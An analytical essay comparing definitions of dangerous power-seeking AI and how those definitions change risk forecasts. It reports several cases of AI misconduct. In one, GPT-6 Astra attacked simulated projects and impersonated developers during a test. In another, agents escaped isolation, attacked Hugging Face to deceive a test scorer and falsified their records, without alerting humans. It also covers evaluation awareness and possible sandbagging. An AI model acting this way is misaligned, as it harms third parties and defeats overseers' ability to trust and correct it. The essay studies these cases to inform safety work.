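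Estimates of the danger differ widely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such risks are a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from extreme power concentration or misalignment. Critch wrote in 2024 that there was about a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. Neither figure comes from a model that others could check.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

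The systems in a gradual disempowerment scenario may have nothing to do with one another beyond sharing an economy. Other dangers arise when AI agents deal with each other directly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the ways this can go wrong into three:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Two self-driving lorries both want to avoid a collision on a narrow bridge, but each has learned a different rule about who gives way.
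- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two countries' defence systems each follow orders to protect their own side, and each treats the other's precautions as preparations for an attack.
- Collusion: agents cooperate when people want them to compete. The pricing programs of two shops learn that every price cut provokes another, so both keep prices high.

No system in these examples needs to malfunction or disobey, so tests of one agent at a time could miss the problem. Hammond and colleagues also warn of emergent agency, in which a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has. For example, if one agent is good at finding flaws in software, another at writing code and a third at imitating a company's staff, each could pass a safety test that the group would fail.

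Carlsmith's definition can cover such a group, because he allows an APS system to consist of many smaller systems. It fits collusion and emergent agency best, since the members work together towards a result. It does not fit the two lorries, which have no joint plan. Calling them a single agent would hide the cause of the crash, which was their failure to coordinate. The same is true of the defence systems. A definition limited to agents, however large, will therefore omit some disasters that groups of agents could cause. Power-intelligence, which measures an agent's influence over others, has a similar limit, because an agent with little influence can still help cause a collision.

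Hammond and colleagues accept that the underlying causes of these problems are not specific to AI, but they think the differences between AI and other agents call for different solutions. Human drivers collide, countries stumble into wars and companies fix prices, and societies have traffic rules, treaties and competition law to deal with them. One important difference is that AI systems can be copied, so a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas a thousand human traders make different ones. AI systems can also act faster, so a regulator who needs a month to investigate a cartel may find that the programs have changed their strategy many times.

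In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, although some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. That rarity has been less reassuring since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Whose alignment?

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, whether a chatbot or an economy, satisfies what humans want. Gradual disempowerment is by definition a failure of alignment in this sense, but it need not be one in the narrower sense that concerns an AI system's objectives. They say that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system successfully pursued the goals its operators gave it.

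The wider sense of "alignment" usefully reminds engineers that well-behaved products are not enough, but it can also mislead. If someone announces that alignment is solved, listeners may think the economy will meet their needs, when the speaker only meant that models do what their developers ask. Describing the social problem as a loss of human influence avoids this confusion.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says it might not be enough for everyone to have a personal AI representative that is perfectly aligned with them. He imagines several communities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might race to make binding threats that rule one out. For him, the question is whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

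An honest adviser might also offer to build its owner a far more productive successor, and say truthfully that the successor has a 90% chance of being aligned. The owner might accept because his competitors are doing the same. If each generation made a similar offer and the chances were independent, the probability that every successor was aligned would fall below half after seven rounds (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), even though the first adviser had not deceived the owner.

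*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might make better decisions while giving people more effective control over their circumstances. Carlsmith does not assume that humans should always keep power either. He wants to avoid disempowerment that AI systems impose on them. Gradual disempowerment is harder to judge by this standard, because people may agree to every step without ever having agreed to the result. The judgment depends largely on whether they can change their minds. For example, a city that lets AI run its buses has kept control if voters can end the arrangement and enough people still know how to run a bus service.

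## Testing the definitions on existing systems

Applying a definition to familiar systems can reveal its faults. The definition is probably too broad if it puts a protein-folding program in the same class as an autonomous hacker, and probably too narrow if it leaves out agents that have already broken into a company. It helps to rate systems on each condition separately, because two systems can get the same overall rating for different reasons.

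### The Property X ratings

Matteucci and colleagues tried this in 2023 with Property X, their label for the cluster of agency, planning and strategic awareness. They rated seven technologies and gave a short reason for each rating:

| Technology | Property X | Their reason, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None or low | No agency or long-term planning, and a narrow domain |
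| Facial recognition | None or low | No agency or strategic planning, but it might model emotions |
| Tesla's self-driving software | None or low | Short-term planning, and it might model other road users |
| A simulated worm that evolves in an artificial environment | Low | It plans, but with very limited strategic awareness |
| ChatGPT | Low to medium | No agency or strategic planning, but it might model what users want |
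| CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy | Medium | Agency and strategic planning in a restricted domain |
| GATO, a DeepMind model that played video games, captioned images and moved a robot arm | High | Planning and strategic awareness in each of many domains |

In the last row, GATO ranks higher than ChatGPT because the rating ignores capability, even though ChatGPT was better at most things people cared about and hardly anyone in 2023 was afraid of GATO. Matteucci and colleagues treat capability as a separate scale and expect serious danger only from systems that are high on both capability and this rating.

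They compare this to electricity generation, where capability corresponds to how much electricity a country generates and Property X to its carbon emissions. A large supply of clean electricity does little harm to the climate, and so does one small coal plant, but a large supply of coal power is dangerous. GATO was like the small coal plant because it had Property X but too little capability to be dangerous. Solving the alignment problem would be like inventing perfect carbon capture.

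The two scales are less independent than the comparison suggests. Matteucci and colleagues point out that a power-seeking system would try to increase its capabilities, and that a more capable system is likely to have a better model of the world, which could make it more strategically aware. A weak system's low Property X rating is therefore a poor guide to how its successors would rate.

The ratings also use "strategic awareness" more loosely than Carlsmith does. Facial recognition gets some credit because it might model human emotions, but recognising a sad face requires no knowledge of what power is useful for. GATO is rated highly for its awareness within each domain, though a system can know how to score points in a video game without knowing what more computing power would allow. CICERO comes closest to Carlsmith's meaning because Diplomacy is about gaining power through alliances and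 betrayals, but its plans concerned only the game board. All seven systems would probably fail Carlsmith's standard, which fits his view in 2021 that the AI systems of the time mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

The ratings reflect only the judgement of the paper's four authors. A dozen other experts could easily rate the same systems separately. Agreement would show that they understand the term in the same way, but they could still all be wrong about a system. DeepMind trained GATO mainly to imitate recorded examples, for instance, so it may have planned much less than its behaviour suggested.

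A rating can also go out of date while the product keeps its name. In early 2023, "ChatGPT" meant a chatbot. OpenAI has since added agents that can act on a user's behalf, so anyone who rates ChatGPT today has to say which model they mean and what it is allowed to do.

### Six systems in late 2026

The table below applies Carlsmith's three conditions and the question of alien motives to six kinds of system. "Open" means tests of other models cannot settle the question.

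| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Alien motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Debatable | No | No | No sign of any motives |
| Self-driving car | No | Yes, but short-term | No | No sign |
| Chat assistant without tools | Possibly | Unknown | It has the knowledge, but may not plan with it | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent | Probably, at hacking (self-reported) | Yes | Probably, at least about access to computers | Unknown |
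| A Claude Mythos model | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| The agents that attacked Hugging Face | Probably, at hacking | Yes | Yes, about access to computers | Probably not |

The protein model is hard to rate on capability. Carlsmith lists research among the tasks that grant power, and the model outperforms any human at one step of biological research. Whether that step counts depends on how large a task has to be. Either way, the model doesn't meet the definition, because it neither plans nor has strategic awareness.

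The self-driving car's ratings for planning and strategic awareness follow Carlsmith's, and it has no superhuman skill that confers power.

A good chat assistant can explain why power is useful, and it might be more persuasive than most people. Conversation alone cannot show whether it plans, and Carlsmith left that question open for text predictors.

There is much more evidence about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, though a lot of it comes from OpenAI. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of this skill, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on that test than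 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

These results are for Astra with special access that ordinary users do not have. They do not compare it with the best human hackers, some of whom can also find unknown flaws in well-defended systems. So Astra probably meets Carlsmith's standard for capability, but OpenAI's tests were not designed to show this.

The best evidence of planning comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, summarises the institute's findings. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked simulated software projects unrelated to its task. It invented identities and earned the developers'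 trust before trying to slip harmful code past them. Doing this takes planning and some understanding of what access to other people's software would make possible.

Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often said the setting might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI is still investigating this, and notes that in real incidents other companies' models have wrongly claimed that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their instructions.

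OpenAI's own tests give a more favourable picture. In one, OpenAI placed an off-limits target next to very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In another, OpenAI simulated what Astra would have done on 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned, and found no sign of a broader misaligned plan in either model.

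The flagged cases suggest familiar motives. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key and used it to read the company's messages without asking. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to eagerness to finish the task and a broad interpretation of what the user allows, which might lead an impatient engineer to do the same.

However, two findings make it hard to rule out alien motives in Astra. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting, and said that low rates of misbehaviour are therefore not substantial evidence either way. Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, so examiners have less chance of noticing an alien motive. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed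 on purpose, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models need their own test results, preferably from the same outside testers who evaluated Astra. Similar training methods at leading companies would not justify giving them Astra's ratings, because Sol and Astra come from one company and still behaved very differently when they faced the same planted target.

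### The July 2026 break-in

The hardest case to classify is a group of agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

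OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specific flaw to break into a program and bring back a piece of secret data as proof. According to the test's creators, about 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

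Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret data without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had cheated. They began a large joint effort to deceive the scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

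About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra played no part.

### Power or a test score?

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, and most gave several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
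|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for the analysis, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The exact counts deserve little weight, but only a very large error would move the scorer from the top of the list.

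The agents therefore sought power in order to get a test score. Credentials and control of other people's computers are useful for many purposes, so taking them without permission is power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Instrumental convergence applies even to a goal as modest as passing a test, so pursuing a score and seeking power are compatible explanations of the agents' behavior.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. A commenter on an essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. This is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a machine that values power for its own sake.

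The agents' interest in power seems to have been shallow. The one that organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, and it appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, though, so it may just have run out of time. Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail, because the results would help the others. An agent that valued its own survival or score above everything else would not have agreed.

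The agents' willingness to help is the hardest part to explain as the pursuit of a score. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the behavior may have been a habit carried over from training. In some instances, the agents also had little to lose by helping. One reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero.

Under Carlsmith's inequality, an agent goes rogue when *p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*. An agent with an impossible task would fail if it behaved well, so its satisfaction with the honest option, *S*, was about zero. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report based on an article in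 Fortune. Failure aversion, *F*, was therefore also about zero. The condition then reduces to *p*(*A* − *I*) > 0, so any chance of success, *p*, is enough if the agent values success, *A*, more than it dislikes breaking the rules, *I*.

Most of the agents carried on with the attack, although many recognised that it was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back in some way. One refused to take part, and another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person. In all the records, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

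The agents' attempts to falsify their own records follow the same pattern. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in doing so, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Nearly all of this behavior was meant to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs of intent to deceive people. But anyone who relied on the falsified records would still have been misled.

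### What each definition makes of the attack

| Definition | Does it cover the agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's APS class (2021) | Probably | They planned and knew what access was for, but nobody has compared their hacking with that of the best human teams |
| Carlsmith's dangerous agents (2025) | Unclear | Their plans covered days, and he generally has in mind more than a month |
| Property X | Yes, with a high rating | Agency, planning and strategic awareness appeared together |
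| Aguirre's autonomy, generality and intelligence | Probably | They worked for days without human help, and at least Sol is a general-purpose model |
| A class limited to alien motives | Probably not | They wanted to pass a test and help one another |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | No | Nothing suggests that they exceed people in virtually all domains |
| Loss of control, as Uuk and colleagues define it | Yes, for several days | OpenAI had failed to predict what they would do and was not steering them |

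The attack counts most against requiring alien motives. People also cheat in exams and cover for colleagues, so the motives behind the attack were familiar ones, and a definition with this requirement would exclude one of the clearest real cases of unauthorised power-seeking by AI. A definition that required superintelligence would exclude it too, but its supporters could reply that the agents did not come close to threatening humanity.

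It is difficult to judge from the outcome how close they came. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped at once early the previous day, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face therefore never had to deal with the whole group at full strength for long, so its success does not show that ordinary defences are adequate. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence calls the attack "a major warning shot". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still considers the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). They are answering different questions, since the attack can be a serious warning about one step in the argument for existential risk while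 providing little evidence about the final step.

The verdicts also depend on whether the definition applies to each agent or to the group. Many of the agents had little time left and knew only their own task. Together they divided up the work, passed on notes when a run was about to end, and reached several goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Leadership was loose, as even the busiest coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents often split these up and passed them on. Tests of single agents would have missed this organisation. Carlsmith's definition can cover the whole group. The Property X table has no row for a group, but one could be added.

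It is uncertain whether newer agents would organise themselves in the same way. After the attack, OpenAI built a test in which an agent finds a simulated message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. On problems like those in the July test, Sol speculated in its reasoning about finding other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, compared with under 4% for Astra. These are OpenAI's own figures, from a model that often suspects it is being tested. They also exclude communication between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI has observed internally.

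## How the definition changes the estimated risk

Carlsmith assigns a probability to each premise of his argument, which makes it easier to see how much the estimated risk depends on which systems the argument covers.

### Carlsmith's numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones did.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Main reason for doubt |
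|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 65% | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | Specialised systems may do the work without planning or strategic awareness |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 65% | 14% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is far from total defeat |
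| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | A future run by AI systems might still be good |

The overall estimate is the product of the six:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to do so. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

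In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but greater confidence in the Possibility premise can't fully explain the increase. If he had become certain of that premise and kept the other five numbers, the product would have been 7.9%. He must therefore have become more worried about a later premise, or about catastrophes that the premises leave out.

These figures are imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Given that uncertainty, the difference between 5% and 7% is too small to be meaningful, but changing the definition can shift the estimate by much more.

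His 40% for Alignment Difficulty, for instance, depends on what "aligned" means. He expects it to be very hard to build a useful APS system that would avoid seeking power in unintended ways in every physically possible situation. But his premise concerns only the situations a system would actually meet after deployment, which developers can influence by monitoring the system or limiting what it can reach. A reader who used the stricter meaning would probably give a much higher number, even if they agreed with him about everything else.

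The estimate for the Possibility premise also depends on wording. The ratings in the previous section suggest that GPT-6 Astra probably meets all three APS conditions. Anyone who accepts those ratings should now put Possibility close to 100%, which brings the product to about 8% if the other probabilities stay the same. But those probabilities should stay the same only if the reader chose them with systems as weak as Astra in mind. Most of the danger in premise 5 comes from stronger systems, and Astra's existence does not show that people can build something far stronger.

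Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many premises makes the estimated risk too low. A person who knew nothing about AI and gave each of six premises a random probability between 10% and 90% would get a product of 1.6% on average. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy, in which forecasters avoid extreme probabilities, forget how strongly the premises are connected, and overlook other routes to the same result. Carlsmith tested for it by rewriting the argument with three premises. He still got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in six premises.

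A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objects that Carlsmith treats the probability of his six-premise scenario as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI. This makes Carlsmith about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter finds far too confident. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that number is much too low.

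### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, asked outsiders to review the report and give their own risk estimates. Its *Alignment report reviewer questions* warned them that some claims were "imprecisely operationalized" and asked only for a loose sense of their views. Ten people published reviews under their own names: the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and the researchers and forecasters Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares. Two more reviewers were anonymous.

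The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over shorter periods, to forecast the same premises. The table shows the median of their final forecasts in May 2023.

| Forecaster | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | Power-Seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
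| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
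| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares merged some of the premises. He put Possibility at 85% and each of two further steps at 95%, which gives an estimated risk of at least 77%.

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the last three. They could have been picturing a broader class that included weaker systems, or they could have pictured the same systems and been more confident that the world would respond well.

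An AI expert among the superforecasters gave two sets of numbers for two readings of "strategic awareness". They differed enough to distort the group's median in an early version of the results, and Carlsmith averaged them. Thorstad asked how much a system had to understand to count as strategically aware, Lifland found the term unclear, and Garfinkel asked what difference it would make if the planning came from separate modules. A reader who thinks a language model's general knowledge is enough for strategic awareness will find the Possibility premise much easier to accept than one who requires a detailed understanding of politics and war.

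On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. Carlsmith notes that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he is not sure the difference justifies so large a gap.

Definitions do not explain most of the disagreement, however. If they did, reviewers who found dangerous systems easy to build would tend to think them unlikely to disempower humanity. Thorstad and an anonymous computer scientist fit this pattern. The computer scientist's Possibility figure was apparently above 99%, and their Disempowerment figure was far below 1%. But Kokotajlo and the anonymous engineer gave high numbers for both premises, and Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel gave low numbers for both. These four probably disagree about the world. For example, Aschenbrenner expects people to correct failures fairly easily with the help of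 other AI systems, while Kokotajlo doubts that society would respond well.

The estimates for the Catastrophe premise, 40% from the superforecasters and 95% from Carlsmith, differ for another reason. Carlsmith considers the premise largely a question of ethics, because it depends on how bad it would be if machines permanently replaced people in charge. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their six numbers only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

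That product is also well below the 1% that the superforecasters gave for the whole scenario. Part of the gap may come from the method, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' products. This can't explain the gap in Kokotajlo's own estimates, where the six numbers multiply to 44% but he put the overall probability at 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and the reviewers' form did not require the overall figure to follow from the premises. Anyone quoting only a forecaster's total should therefore check whether it covers the six-premise scenario or every catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

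### A class and a part of it

An example with invented numbers shows how a definition can produce an impossible result. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk twice, first for all highly capable AI systems, including tools, and then for only the superintelligent agents among them.

| Premise | Broad class | Narrow class |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Incentives | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 0.20 | 0.60 |
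| Power-Seeking | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Disempowerment | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | About 2% | About 8% |

Each number looks reasonable. Capable tools are easier to build than superintelligent agents, so the broad class gets a higher number for Possibility. A typical tool is easier to control and would gain little if it sought power, so the later numbers are lower.

But the totals cannot both be the risk from their class. Every superintelligent agent belongs to the broad class, so a catastrophe caused by such an agent is also a catastrophe caused by a member of the broad class. The probabilities have to satisfy

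$$P(\text{broad}) = P(\text{narrow}) + P(\text{only other members})$$

Here *P*(broad) is the probability that something in the broad class causes a catastrophe, and *P*(narrow) is the probability that a superintelligent agent does. The last term is the probability that other members of the broad class cause a catastrophe and superintelligent agents do not. This term cannot be negative, so if *P*(narrow) is 8%, *P*(broad) is at least 8%.

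One possible fault is that the forecaster's estimates are inconsistent. Premise 4 says that *some* deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage. A forecaster who pictures an average member of the broad class, such as a translation program, will give too low a number, because one dangerous exception is enough to make the premise true. The same mistake is easy to make with premise 5. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 17% for the broad class and 15% for the narrow one, which is possible. Including the fourth gives 9% and 12%, which implies that superintelligent agents are more likely to do a trillion dollars of damage than AI systems in general, even though the broad class includes those agents.

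The premises may also miss routes to catastrophe. Premise 3 is that safe systems of the given class will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. This is probably false for a class full of translation programs and protein models, because most of its members are fairly easy to make safe. A few superintelligent agents in the class could still escape control. So 2% may be a fair estimate of the chance that all six premises hold for the broad class, but it is not the total risk from that class, because catastrophes can also happen if premise 3 is false.

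A forecaster can identify the fault by imagining a world where superintelligent agents have taken over and asking whether the six premises would be true of the broad class in that world. If so, the estimates are inconsistent and at least one number has to change; otherwise, the forecaster has to add the missing routes. In the example, if tools and weaker agents added one percentage point of risk on their own, the total for the broad class would be about 9%.

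There are two ways to correct the numbers: raise the lower total or reduce the narrow estimate. The rule shows that the two figures conflict, but not which one is wrong. Someone who is confident that the risk from all AI is only 2% has to reduce the narrow estimate.

Tools also create risks that Carlsmith's argument can't cover by changing its probability estimates. For example, a person could use an obedient system to seize power, or smaller harms could slowly accumulate. A warning about superintelligent agents therefore can't be extended to AI in general just by widening the definition, because the broader conclusion needs its own premises.

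A broad class of catastrophes should be given at least as high a probability as a narrower class within it. Lifland's published estimates meet this condition, with 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that AI brings about. Forecasts are comparable only if they share an end date and a definition of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' estimates have different end dates. They gave a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from APS systems by 2070. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which together make 2.4%. Nearly any AGI that escaped control would presumably be an APS system, so the higher figure for AGI would be inconsistent if it didn't cover an additional 130 years.

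### When will it arrive?

The date at which people expect "AGI" or "human-level AI" depends heavily on what they count as an example.

| What has to arrive | Source | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| The "first general AI system" | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2047 |
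| Machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2023 survey | 2116 |
| AI better than the 90th-percentile professional at every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who takes part. Its question on weakly general AI requires a single system to pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, and to do well at a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The other question requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, high scores on exam and programming questions, and the ability to direct a robot as it assembles a model car. The forecast date for this harder question is about four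 years later. Neither question requires a system to pursue a project coherently for weeks or to understand power, so neither date is a forecast of when APS systems will exist.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and when they would be able to do every occupation. The forecast for occupations was 69 years later. This gap is strange, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The two questions describe almost the same event, and the gap mostly shows how people react to wording. "Every task" may make people think of a clever program, and "every occupation" of a world without nurses or carpenters. An argument about the end of human work that uses the earlier date therefore depends on how the question was phrased.

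The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Together, the two answers suggest only about a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median would be later.

The clearest comparison comes from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters predicted and debated various risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", defined by a list of tests much like Metaculus's harder one, would exist by 2060. They gave only a 13% chance that AI that could cheaply replace human labour altogether, or transform the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and are too old to rely on for timelines, but they still show the effect of the definition because the same group of forecasters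 gave both estimates.

Used as the Possibility premise with Carlsmith's other five numbers, 50% gives a total risk of about 4%, and 13% gives about 1%. Neither calculation is sound, because the probabilities of the later premises also depend on the definition. AI that could replace all human labour would be much more able to disempower people than AI that had passed a list of tests. Combining a date from a definition that is easy to meet with a danger estimate from a demanding one makes the risk look both near and severe, while the reverse makes it look remote and mild.

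### A survey without a class

Some estimates do not define a class of dangerous systems. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their judgements after seeing those of others. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies continued as they were.

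The study sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than Carlsmith does, so its figure is less alarming than it sounds beside his 5% by 2070. An event counts if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a civilisation-scale loss such as the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $160 billion in damage, would have qualified. Carlsmith's premise 4 requires $1 trillion in damage, ten times the study's threshold, and two further premises must hold before that damage amounts to an existential catastrophe.

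The systems also differ. A system needs neither plans nor an understanding of power to contribute to false information, fraud, discrimination, inequality or environmental harm, which are all among the 24 risks. A recommendation program could spread a damaging rumour, and a data centre could strain a region's water supply regardless of its models' goals. The category closest to Carlsmith's subject is dangerous capabilities, which the experts ranked among the five most severe risks, along with competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information.

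With practical, affordable safeguards, the experts thought the chance of catastrophe would remain above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. MIT argues that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under most established risk-management frameworks. This is a reasonable case for stronger safeguards across many uses of AI, but it does little to show which systems a rule about loss of control should cover.

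The 18 figures also can't be combined into one overall risk, because they don't show how much the risks overlap. A cyberattack, for example, might also spread false information. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together.

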